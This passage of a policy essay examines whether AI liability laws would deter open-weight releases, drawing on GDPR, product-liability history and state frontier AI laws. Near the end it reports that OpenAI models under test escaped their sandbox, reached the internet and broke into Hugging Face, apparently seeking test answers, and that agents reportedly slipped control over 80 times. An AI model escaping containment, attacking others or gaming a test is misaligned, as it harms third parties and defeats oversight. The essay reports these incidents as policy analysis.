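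Surveys do not show whether liability would stop small developers from releasing models. Mozilla's survey covers developers who use models, not those who release them. Of 1,411 respondents, 26 percent named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge with open models, about the same as the 27 percent who named computing costs. Those who had stopped using open models were no more likely than continuing users to cite compliance. This suggests that legal worries are not driving many users away, but the category is too broad to isolate concerns about liability.

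The lack of known cancellations is limited evidence that liability would not deter small developers, because cancelled releases go unnoticed unless developers announce them, and no broad AI liability statute has yet taken effect in the United States. However, small organisations that object to a law often say so publicly, as Civitai did. Small developers also keep publishing even though ordinary negligence law already applies to them. For example, Ai2 announced a week of fully open releases on 30 November 2026. They evidently tolerate or ignore their present legal risk, but this does not show how they would respond to a larger one.

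### Apps after Europe's data protection law

Better evidence exists on how small producers respond to other digital rules. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts how organisations use personal data, with fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of annual revenue, whichever is larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. Each quarter, they recorded which apps were available, which had disappeared and roughly how many people used them. Because they discovered many new apps late, they compared each quarter's new apps after equal periods of observation.

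About 100,000 apps a quarter had been leaving the store, but 600,000 left in the second quarter of 2018. The number of new apps fell by 47.2 percent after the law took effect. The apps that left around that time accounted for only about 3.3 percent of usage, so users lost little. The drop in new apps may have mattered more, because the number that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent. This suggests that developers could not easily tell in advance which apps would succeed. If the same is true of AI models, the public could lose valuable models even when a law discourages only releases that look unpromising.

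The study has no proper control group, because GDPR applies to any company that handles the data of people in the EU. In the year after GDPR took effect, 42.1 percent of apps from EU developers left the store. For developers in six countries outside the EU, the share ranged from 37.7 to 50 percent. GDPR might have affected developers everywhere, or something else might have driven apps out. Janßen and colleagues favour the first explanation and point out that 29.7 percent of apps requesting sensitive information had left within one quarter, compared with 15.6 percent of other apps.

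In *Response* (2022), Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns, computer scientists at Oxford, conclude that the study largely measured Google's removal of outdated apps. In December 2017 Google announced that it would require apps to meet newer technical standards, and it began removing outdated ones. Kollnig and Binns show that the Play Store lost 116,654 apps in a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and the total in its store declined only gradually.

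Their criticism is strong for the apps that left but weaker for the drop in new apps. Janßen and colleagues found that new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clean-up cannot explain. But in both stores the decline began before GDPR took effect, so it could reflect a maturing market as well as developers preparing for the law. The 47.2 percent figure therefore does not isolate the law's effect.

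A survey in the same study gives more direct evidence of developers' decisions. In October 2019, Janßen and colleagues questioned 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of GDPR's new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had finished an app and then decided not to launch it. One developer withdrew several small apps "in order to minimize the risk" from an uncertain legal situation. The survey missed developers who had left the market, so it may understate the effect, but respondents may also have blamed GDPR for apps they would have dropped anyway.

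Among developers who relied on advertising, 38 percent also reported lower revenue under GDPR. Most open-weight developers do not sell advertising or users' data, so a liability law would raise their costs but would not reduce their income in this way.

### Small forums and Bluesky

Under the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act, sites of every size that let users post must assess the risk of illegal content and take steps to reduce it. LFGSS, a London cycling forum with about 50,000 monthly users, ran on donations of a few hundred pounds a month. Computing's *Online Safety Act's obligations spark concern among small site owners* reported that the forum's administrator had announced it would close, expecting the legal work to cost "likely tens of thousands" and fearing personal liability.

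Such announcements attracted wide coverage, but few forums closed. Gilbert (2025), in *Should the government repeal the Online Safety Act?*, cites a count of 22 by the technology lawyer Neil Brown. LFGSS and The Hamster Forum had closed temporarily but were back online by then. Brown can count only the closures he hears about, and his count may leave out foreign sites that stayed open but blocked British visitors. The discussion site Lobsters planned to do this, according to Archive Team's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*.

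Gilbert tried the compliance process himself. He found an 84-page guide to risk assessment, a 33-page form and circular instructions, and he sympathised with volunteers who gave up. But at least one small books forum completed its assessment, and Gilbert thought the chance of enforcement against a harmless hamster forum was "vanishingly small". The regulator, Ofcom, has acknowledged that new rules create uncertainty and has published a guide for small services. Some owners seem to have reacted to the maximum penalty and the paperwork rather than to a realistic risk of punishment.

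Bluesky, a small social media company, offers a more direct comparison between small and large firms. Mississippi passed a law in 2024 requiring platforms to verify every user's age and obtain parental consent for children. The Supreme Court let it take effect in August 2025 while a legal challenge continued, and Bluesky blocked access from the state on 22 August. Bluesky's *Our Response to Mississippi’s Age Assurance Law* (2025) cites penalties of up to $10,000 per user and says that the company's small team could not spare the resources to build the required systems. Dreamwidth, a blogging site, also blocked Mississippi, according to the digital-rights group EFF (2025).

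Meta, YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and X stayed in Mississippi. None of them had introduced the required checks when Bluesky returned, for adults only, on 8 December, according to the Mississippi Free Press article *Bluesky Is Back for Mississippi Adults*. Meta said it was still assessing its options while the case went through the courts. The large companies' decision to stay therefore does not show that they complied. They may have been better able to bear the risk of breaking the law while they waited for a ruling.

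Size does not fully explain Bluesky's decision either. The same small team complied with the UK's Online Safety Act, and in September 2025 it agreed to add age checks in South Dakota and Wyoming. The UK required checks only for certain content and features, whereas Bluesky objected to Mississippi's requirement that it check every user and keep track of which ones were children. A small firm may therefore accept some duties but withdraw over others that cost more or that it considers wrong.

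### Rules that exempt small developers

GDPR, the Online Safety Act and Mississippi's law all placed duties on small organisations, which had to spend money or staff time on compliance whether or not anyone came to harm. Most frontier AI proposals would not impose such duties on small developers. SB 1047 would not have required Ai2, Arcee or the Swiss project to buy audits or document tests, so we can infer little from the app and forum evidence about how they would have reacted. We also cannot use that evidence to predict whether Meta or Nvidia would keep publishing the models that smaller firms adapt.

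An exemption reassures only developers who know about it and trust it. More than 130 founders opposed SB 1047 even though its supporters said it would not apply to the vast majority of start-ups. Some founders may have misunderstood the bill, some may have expected to grow large enough to be covered, and others were worried about losing Meta's models. The return of LFGSS and The Hamster Forum suggests that alarm over a new rule sometimes fades, at least where the real risk is low.

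The comparison fits the AI LEAD Act better, because that bill has no such exemption. But the burden would differ, because the Act would not require most American developers to file anything before publishing. They would mainly face legal fees, possible insurance premiums and the risk of a lawsuit. A company with few assets might accept the risk of a lawsuit. A graduate student who publishes a model without forming a company is more like the LFGSS administrator, with personal savings at risk and little or no income from the project. If the Act discouraged anyone, unpaid individuals and volunteer groups would probably be among the first.

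Publishing weights also makes it hard to withdraw from just one state. Bluesky could block one state, continue everywhere else and return less than four months later. A small developer could refuse downloads from a state whose law it feared, but anyone who downloaded the weights elsewhere could send a copy there. If that risk seemed too great, the developer would have to withhold the weights from everyone.

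## What happened when liability reached suppliers in other industries?

In the early 1990s, American chemical companies had to decide whether to keep selling plastics to medical implant makers, after patients sued them over implants that other firms had designed. The chemical companies sold general-purpose materials, earned almost nothing from implants and did not control how customers used the materials. In some ways, they were like a company that publishes a model's weights. Economists have measured what happened when the chemical companies stopped supplying implant makers.

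### Five cents' worth of Teflon

Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw-joint implants. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved its product in 1983 and surgeons liked it, but after several years they found that many of the implants were breaking up and damaging bone. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, a much richer company that had supplied about five cents' worth of material for each implant. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, count 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and their spouses.

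DuPont won every case that went to trial, but doing so took ten years. Galasso and Luo put its defence costs at more than $40 million and its sales for jaw implants at a few thousand dollars. The House Judiciary Committee's report *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* gives lower figures for both: "several million dollars" in costs and less than $100 in sales. Even with the lower cost figure and the higher sales figure, DuPont spent hundreds of times as much on its defence as it made in sales.

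Since the 1950s, DuPont had relied on a legal rule that protects suppliers of sound components, and had warned customers that it did not make its materials for medical use. The rule helped DuPont win, but the company still had to pay to defend itself in case after case. When President Bill Clinton signed a law to protect such suppliers, he noted that they had never been found liable but feared the cost of defending themselves (Clinton (1998), in *Statement on Signing the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*).

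Lawsuits over silicone breast implants further alarmed suppliers. Patients sued Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, which filed for bankruptcy in 1995. They also sued silicone suppliers such as General Electric and Union Carbide. According to the House Judiciary Committee, several major studies had found no significant link between these implants and connective tissue disease by 1998. The suppliers may therefore have been paying to fight claims over a harm the implants did not cause, whereas Vitek's jaw implants had failed.

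Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992. In January 1993 DuPont wrote to customers that there was "a very strong presumption against sales to customers making permanent implants", and gave them about a year to find other suppliers. It would still sell material for temporary implants, but only under contracts that dealt with the legal risk. In a survey for the device makers' trade association, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. The association was lobbying for legal protection, so it had an interest in reporting a crisis, but DuPont's letter shows that at least one major supplier was leaving the permanent implant market.

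These companies lost very little by leaving the implant market. Permanent implants used about 0.002 percent as much polyester yarn as other markets did, according to the House Judiciary Committee.

Galasso and Luo explain the decision with a simple model. Suppose the most each buyer would pay for a unit of material varies evenly from nothing to $1. Without legal risk, the supplier earns the most by charging 50 cents, and half the buyers purchase. If each unit brings an expected legal cost of 20 cents, the most profitable price is 60 cents and 40 percent of buyers remain. At a legal cost of 60 cents, the price is 80 cents and only 20 percent remain. Above $1, no buyer would pay enough to cover the legal cost, so the supplier stops selling to these buyers and keeps selling to everyone else.

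### What happened to implant research

To measure the effect on innovation, Galasso and Luo examined 46,645 American medical device patents applied for from 1985 to 1995. Using the patent office's narrow technical categories, they counted a category as implant technology if at least 80 percent of its patents concerned implants. They then compared these categories with all other medical devices before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. They left out jaw and breast implants because failed products and lawsuits against manufacturers could have discouraged that research directly.

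After 1990, patenting in implants fell 36 percent relative to other devices. Each implant category gained about 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 expected if it had kept pace. The shortfall began in 1990, and by 1995 it was four times as large as in the first year. Applications to the FDA for high-risk implants also fell relative to other high-risk devices, by about half in Galasso and Luo's preferred estimate.

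Firms of every size patented less. Relative to each group's average patenting, the decline was about 18 percent for the six largest patent holders, 38 percent for the broader group of firms with more than 40 patents, and 21 percent for those with four or fewer. The very largest firms could offer suppliers better insurance and look abroad for materials. The decline was greater among firms with more than 40 patents than among the smallest inventors, although the debate about small AI developers might suggest the opposite.

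The suits against the chemical companies reduced innovation among their customers, but Galasso and Luo found no significant fall in the companies' own patents for the affected plastics, even at DuPont. Demand from other industries still made that research worthwhile.

The decline could also have happened because patients became afraid of implants in general, or because implant makers feared being sued themselves. Galasso and Luo found no significant drop in implant operations relative to other procedures. They also found that patenting fell much more among American implant makers than among foreign ones, which faced the same American patients and courts but could more easily buy materials abroad. This is good evidence that the supply of materials mattered.

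Patenting began to fall two years before Dow's withdrawal and three years before DuPont's letter. Some firms may have seen the shortage coming, but implant makers' fears about their own liability could also explain the early part of the decline.

Dissenters on the House Judiciary Committee denied that there was a shortage, pointing out that a 1997 industry register still listed several manufacturers for almost every permanent implant supposedly at risk. They suggested that device makers could promise to cover their suppliers' legal costs or add suppliers to their insurance. The register does not contradict the patent evidence, since manufacturers could keep making existing products from stockpiled materials while cutting back on new ones. Insurance worked for some, but many small device makers could not make a promise worth much to a company like DuPont.

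Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act in August 1998. It protects companies that supply raw materials and parts for implants, as long as they take no part in designing, testing or producing the implant and what they supply is not defective. They can ask a court to dismiss a case early, before most of the legal costs arise. By 2016 suppliers had invoked the Act five times and won each time.

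Implant patenting recovered over the four or five years after the Act. Galasso and Luo treat the recovery as only suggestive evidence of the Act's effect, because device makers had also been finding new suppliers and offering them better insurance. Patenting did not rise above its earlier trend to make up for the lost years, which suggests that firms had abandoned projects rather than postponed them. Using four common types of device, Galasso and Luo estimate the loss at $4.1 billion a year at least, but this estimate does not fully account for injuries that the missing devices might have caused. The study therefore shows a large chilling effect on invention but does not settle whether the public was worse off overall.

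### Why Cessna stopped making small planes

Cessna decided in the mid-1980s to stop making piston-engined aircraft, the small propeller planes that most private pilots fly. Piper, a competitor, was in bankruptcy by 1991, according to AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024). GAO's *General Aviation* (2001), a report by Congress's audit agency, shows that American manufacturers shipped 18,000 aircraft of all kinds for private and business flying in 1978 and 928 in 1994.

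Aircraft manufacturers blamed liability for their falling production. An industry study put the cost of claims and legal defence at $24 million in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. In 1987 the three main makers of single-engine planes said that liability was costing them $70,000 to $100,000 for each aircraft they built. That figure included the cost of accidents in planes sold decades earlier, because there was no time limit on lawsuits. As production fell, the companies had fewer new planes over which to spread the cost. Cessna remained liable for its planes that were still flying after it stopped production.

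Peterman's *General Aviation Engineering in a Product Liability Environment* (1994) makes the industry's case in more detail. For one company's engine line, outside legal expenses and losses from 1982 to 1992 averaged 51 percent of engineering spending. Some manufacturers removed advice on how a pilot without instrument training could get safely out of cloud from their manuals, because lawyers had argued that it encouraged pilots to fly there. Some firms destroyed old engineering records that a claimant might use.

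In August 1994 the General Aviation Revitalization Act barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over small aircraft and parts more than 18 years old. Cessna had promised to resume making small aircraft if Congress acted. According to Haines in *High hopes*, it broke ground on a new factory in May 1995 and started production in July 1996. The industry's total shipments reached 2,816 in 2000, three times the 1994 figure but less than a sixth of the 1978 figure.

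Liability was not the only reason for the collapse. GAO's experts also blamed recessions, fuel and maintenance costs, the loss of a tax credit, competition from used planes and home-built kits, and declining interest in flying. After 1994, a growing economy and shared ownership of business jets helped the recovery. Lower legal costs did not make flying cheaper. The average price of a new piston aircraft rose 25 percent after inflation between 1994 and 1999, partly because manufacturers were building more advanced planes. Cessna's decision is stronger evidence of liability's effect than the industry totals, because the company promised to return if the law passed and then did so.

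Economists disagree about how liability affected safety. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, conclude that it made flying more dangerous by discouraging sales of new planes. They estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Attributing that increase to liability depends on blaming liability for the fall in sales, which had several causes.

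Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the 18-year cutoff to study pilots and owners instead. When a plane passed that age, its design was already fixed, but its owner could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer after a crash. The chance of an accident fell by about 13.6 percent, as Tabarrok reports in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), apparently because owners and pilots took more care. This would not apply to someone who uses an AI model to attack a hospital because, unlike a careless pilot, who risks their own life, the attacker wants to cause damage and does not expect compensation.

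### Childhood vaccines and the 1986 scheme

A similar dispute arose in the 1980s over the whooping cough vaccine, which children received in a combined injection called DTP. Parents feared that it caused brain damage, especially after a 1982 television documentary, though later research did not confirm this. The Supreme Court described the consequences in Bruesewitz v. Wyeth (2011). Parents filed only nine product liability suits against DTP manufacturers between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew from the market, and the third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales.

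Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. A tax on each dose pays for a fund that families can claim from without proving that the manufacturer was careless. They must apply to the fund before suing a manufacturer, and the Act limits the claims they can then bring. Unlike the laws for implant suppliers and aircraft makers, the Act gave injured people another source of compensation in exchange for restricting their right to sue.

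Here too, lawsuits were only one cause of the supply problems. Companies had been leaving the vaccine business since the 1960s because prices were low and meeting safety rules was expensive, and mergers continued to reduce their number after 1986. Production problems at Lederle also contributed to the 1984 shortage of DTP vaccine. Galasso and Luo cite research by the economist Amy Finkelstein, who studied three policies that encouraged the use of existing vaccines and found 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new ones. One of the policies was the 1986 scheme, but the other two increased demand directly, so the combined result does not show the effect of limiting liability alone.

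### When liability encourages innovation

These three cases are well known partly because supply broke down, so they are a poor guide to the usual effect of liability. Broader studies have found that liability often encourages research. In a 1993 study of large American manufacturers in the 1980s, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that spending on research and development rose with liability costs at low and moderate levels, as firms looked for safer designs, but fell at very high levels. At the average level in their sample, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by 15 percent.

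As Viscusi acknowledges in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, that result compares different firms and so cannot easily separate cause from effect. Companies that do a lot of research may face more lawsuits simply because their products are new. He is also much more critical of product liability than the 1993 result might suggest, because he thinks courts treat unfamiliar risks too harshly. In one of his experiments, state judges advised a company which of two drugs to sell. The older drug killed one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the newer drug was one in 150,000, but this was uncertain, and 57 percent of the judges chose the older drug.

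In another of Viscusi's experiments, mock jurors were more inclined to punish a company that had weighed the costs and benefits of a safety measure before deciding against it. Jurors might react the same way to an AI developer that measured how easily people could misuse its model and then published the weights because the benefits seemed to outweigh the risk.

Before they studied implants, Galasso and Luo had found evidence that liability can encourage innovation. In a 2017 article, they found that patenting of medical devices fell significantly in states that reduced doctors' liability for malpractice. Doctors who fear lawsuits have a reason to buy equipment that prevents injuries, so weaker liability shrinks the market for it. These reforms changed liability for the users of devices rather than the suppliers of materials, which helps explain why the two studies had opposite results.

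Galasso and Luo's most recent study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), follows leading medical device firms after product liability lawsuits. Both the defendants and other firms selling the same kinds of device became less likely to introduce new products of those kinds. Their introductions of other devices were unaffected, and they did not slow their patenting. An AI company might similarly keep developing models but publish fewer of them.

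Liability could also encourage AI developers to invest in safeguards that survive fine-tuning, which would benefit everyone who uses open models. But if closed release is a cheaper way to reduce the risk, liability may encourage that instead, and research spending could then rise even as open releases fell.

### How closely the implant case fits open weights

Galasso and Luo suggest that AI suppliers could well withdraw, as implant suppliers did. They expect suppliers to withdraw when a few large companies supply many industries, small customers may go bankrupt and leave the supplier to be sued, and nobody can predict the harm well enough to insure against it. A company like Meta would be in this position if a five-person firm fine-tuned one of Meta's models, injured someone and could not pay.

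Like DuPont, large developers earn little directly from the risky use, but any indirect gains give them a reason to continue that DuPont lacked. However, DuPont could have raised its price. A developer that gives its weights away has no price to raise, so it must cover the whole legal cost from whatever else it gains or stop publishing.

DuPont also had much more control over its buyers than an open-weight developer has. It knew its implant customers well enough to write to them, and it could refuse them while selling the same material to carmakers. An open-weight developer cannot pick out the few people who will misuse its model, so it can refuse them only by refusing everyone. Withdrawal is therefore a bigger step for the developer than it was for DuPont, and it would harm the public more, because students and clinics would lose access along with attackers. Selling access to a closed model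 is closer to how DuPont handled temporary implants, which it kept supplying on terms that let it manage the risk.

A powerful model could do more harm than a defective implant, but lawsuits may be less likely. An implant injures one patient at a time, and the patient can find out who made it, whereas the victims of a large cyberattack may be unable to trace the model. DuPont left the market without losing a trial. A developer might also withdraw because of legal costs alone, but only if people sue. DuPont had supplied implant makers for about 30 years under much the same legal rules before Vitek collapsed, and developers that publish weights today might likewise stop after their first wave of lawsuits.

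Implant makers had to buy more plastic when their stocks ran out. If a developer stopped releasing open-weight models, by contrast, small firms would keep the ones they had already downloaded and lose only newer ones. Because the developer could not take those copies back, it would, like Cessna, still be liable for products it had stopped supplying. Stopping would protect it only from claims over future models.

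These differences are too large to use the 36 percent fall in implant patents as a forecast for open models. The case's relevance also depends on who can sue. DuPont's costs came from hundreds of private claims in more than 40 states. The AI LEAD Act would let individuals bring similar claims, so the implant case is a serious warning about that bill. SB 1047 gave its new right to sue only to California's Attorney General, who would have had little reason to file hundreds of suits over one model.

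## Why expect large companies to comply?

DuPont could stop supplying implant makers because it did not need their business. Supporters of AI liability bills think the largest AI developers are in a different position, because they could not afford to give up customers in California, let alone in the whole United States. Their argument has four premises:

- The rule applies to any company that does business in the jurisdiction, so moving an office does not escape it.
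- The market is worth too much to abandon.
- Complying costs little beside the cost of training a frontier model.
- The companies have already promised to do much of what the rule asks.

*Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, a press release of 21 August 2024, gives the fullest statement of the argument. OpenAI had claimed that companies would leave California if the bill passed. Senator Scott Wiener answered that this "tired argument" made no sense, because the bill applied to companies doing business in California wherever they were based. He added that OpenAI had repeatedly committed to the safety evaluations in the bill, and that the industry had wrongly predicted that companies would leave over California's data privacy law.

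Sunny Gandhi, of the advocacy group Encode Justice, wrote in CalMatters' *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point that AI regulation will hurt* that the bill applied only to companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on the most advanced models, and that Google and Meta were lobbying against safety commitments they had already made in public. Neither Wiener nor Gandhi says outright that the Californian market is too valuable to abandon, but the argument depends on it, because a company could escape the rule by giving up its customers there.

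### Can a state reach a company that has moved away?

A US state's courts can hear any claim against a company that is incorporated or has its headquarters there. Otherwise, the claim has to be connected to something the company deliberately did in the state. In Ford v. Montana (2021), Ford argued that Montana's courts could not hear a case about a fatal crash there because it had first sold the car elsewhere. The Supreme Court disagreed, since Ford advertised, sold and serviced the same model in Montana. A developer that sells subscriptions to Californians is in much the same position. If its service harmed them, it could not avoid a lawsuit in California by moving to Texas.

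Moving would still have some legal effect. A developer headquartered in California can be sued there over an attack on a hospital in Ohio. If the developer moved to Texas, the hospital would probably have to sue in Ohio or Texas.

A research group that uploads weights and sells nothing has a better defence. In J. McIntyre v. Nicastro (2011), the Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts had no power over an English manufacturer whose machine had injured a worker there. The manufacturer had sold through an American distributor and had not sought customers in New Jersey in particular. A federal appeals court weakened this kind of defence in 2025 by letting a Californian sue the Canadian company Shopify in California over data collected from his phone, although Shopify treated Californians like everyone else. But Shopify allegedly knew that the phone was in California, whereas an open-weight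 developer does not know who is running its model. Meta and Google could not use this defence in California, because both have their headquarters there.

The Constitution also limits how states can regulate interstate commerce. Courts strike down state laws that favour local businesses, and occasionally laws whose burden on trade clearly exceeds their local benefits. In National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small spaces. Nearly all of California's pork came from other states, whose farmers had to change their barns to keep selling there.

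That ruling supports Wiener's premise, because it lets a state set conditions on sales within its borders even if producers elsewhere must change how they work. A company that moved its office out of California but kept selling there would probably still have to comply. The ruling would not clearly let California regulate a model that a Texas company trained in Texas and offered to nobody in California, so a company could probably escape the law by leaving the California market. Some of SB 1047's duties began before training, long before any sale, and these would have been easier to challenge than its rules on release.

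The federal government might remove a state's rule altogether. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, but Congress can. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act would, for three years, block state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. It would leave generally applicable laws in place, so ordinary negligence claims would probably survive.

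A company can also stay in a state and challenge the rule in court. Elon Musk's xAI sued California in December 2025 over a law that makes developers disclose what data they train on. In its complaint, xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime," according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that the company sued Colorado over its AI law in April 2026. The California case is now on appeal, and the Open Markets Institute has joined a brief defending the law.

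### What the market is worth to a company that gives its model away

California's transparency law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. More than a tenth of Americans live in California. If a company just above the threshold earned a tenth of its revenue there, leaving would cost it about $50 million in sales every year, while the maximum fine for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million. It would make sense for such a company to stay even if it expected occasional fines.

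California also depends on these companies for tax revenue. Insurance Journal's *AI Regulation Battle Looms in California Despite Trump Threats* (2026) reports that AI has boosted the income tax withheld by companies such as Apple, Nvidia and Alphabet, which brings the state an estimated $10 billion. "Where do you think this money comes from?" Newsom asked. Legislators worried about losing that revenue may weaken a bill before any company has to decide whether to comply.

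Large companies are likely to stay in California because the market is valuable, but that is little reason to expect them to keep publishing weights. A developer earns its Californian revenue from subscriptions, advertising and cloud services, and would keep all of it if its next model were closed. It would lose only the indirect gains from publishing, such as reputation or an advantage over a competitor.

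Gandhi's comparison with training costs has a similar weakness. Suppose a company spends $500 million on training a model, and the tests, audits and legal advice required by law cost $5 million. Compliance adds only 1 percent, which would hardly stop anyone from training a frontier model. But when the company decides whether to publish the weights, it has already spent the $500 million either way, so it will compare what publishing would bring in with the extra cost of doing so. That extra cost may be small, since much of the $5 million would be needed for a closed release as well. The main additions would be tests of what strangers could do by fine-tuning the model and any added risk of having to pay damages.

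The companies' earlier promises are better evidence that they can comply with the law than that they will. CSIS notes that 20 leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, promising to assess the risks of their models and publish safety frameworks. Companies that kept those promises already have staff and procedures for much of what SB 53 requires. But KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers. A law would make such promises harder to abandon. That is a good reason to pass one, and it also helps explain why companies might oppose a law that requires what they have already promised.

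OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it. In August 2026 it asked California to make SB 53 stricter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed the request but found OpenAI's account of its earlier support "a little funny". A company's opposition to a bill is therefore a poor guide to what it will do once the bill becomes law. But OpenAI asked that developers be required to monitor models during training and strengthen their security, which is very different from asking to be held liable for harm done by people who alter its models.

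### When one jurisdiction's rules spread to others

If a company must meet one jurisdiction's rules, it may decide to follow them everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, studied how this happens with European regulation in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She identified five conditions:

- **Market size.** Leaving the market would cost companies more than adjusting to its rules.
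- **Regulatory capacity.** The government has the expertise and the powers to enforce its rules.
- **Strict standards.** The rules are stricter than those elsewhere, so a company that meets them usually satisfies other governments too.
- **Inelastic targets.** The rules depend on something that cannot easily move, such as where consumers live, and companies cannot avoid them by relocating.
- **Non-divisibility.** For legal, technical or economic reasons, companies find it better to follow one standard everywhere than to make a different version for each market.

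The European Union, with about 450 million people, clearly meets the first condition, and its AI rules are relatively strict. CSIS finds that they cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law. Regulatory capacity is weaker. The EU unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 staff when it gained its powers (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

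Whether companies can easily avoid an AI rule by moving depends on how legislators write it. A company can avoid a rule about where it trains its models by moving its researchers, but it can't avoid a rule about where it sells them without giving up the customers there. This is the economic reasoning behind Wiener's point about doing business in California.

Companies can't easily vary some parts of an AI model by market. They normally train a model once for all their customers, so decisions about training data and most safety tests affect everyone. They can often change a closed service afterwards for one country, such as by adding filters or refusing users there, but this isn't always enough. American export controls led Anthropic to disable two models for every customer.

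A downloadable model is much harder to keep within one territory, because people can pass copies across borders. A licence that forbids use in California would probably stop most law-abiding companies from using the model there, but an attacker anywhere could ignore the licence and use the weights against a Californian hospital. A developer worried about California's rule would therefore have to consider every copy in the world.

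In Bradford's theory, this should help strict rules spread, because the developer has one model and must make it acceptable to the strictest large market. But she had in mind companies that want to keep selling the product. An AI developer can keep its Californian customers by offering them a closed model, without publishing weights anywhere. So one strict jurisdiction could, worldwide, either improve the testing of open models or reduce their number. We cannot tell from Bradford's conditions which is more likely.

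### What companies did under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The argument that large companies would comply is no longer only theoretical, because California and the EU now have frontier AI rules in force and New York's take effect in January. FPF compares the fines in the American laws, and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports the European fines.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
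|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| Main duties of the largest developers | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | Register, publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Document models and training data, reduce serious risks from the most advanced models |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

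Under SB 53, companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and the state checks their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) points out that California still has to make basic choices about applying the law, such as how detailed companies' frameworks should be. Leading developers have accepted the duty to publish. Anthropic, for example, released a framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, before the law took effect.

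It is harder to tell whether companies follow their frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said the model had reached that level of risk but that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said the group had misread it. The dispute shows a weakness in judging companies against rules they write themselves, since a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one.

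A more serious incident followed in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the isolated test system, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions in a few hours and stopped the attack on its own.

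OpenAI disclosed what had happened, but SB 53 had not required it to. KQED explains that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes this kind of safety test. Wiener told KQED that he still thought the law was strong. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that by September he was saying California should have kept to his original, broader proposal. OpenAI may well have complied with SB 53, but the law required very little of it in this case.

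California instead turned to older laws. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than "publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has published detailed reports, notified the organisations affected and dealt constructively with Bonta's office. If his allegations are true, a leading developer obstructed a regulator in its home state without having to leave the state.

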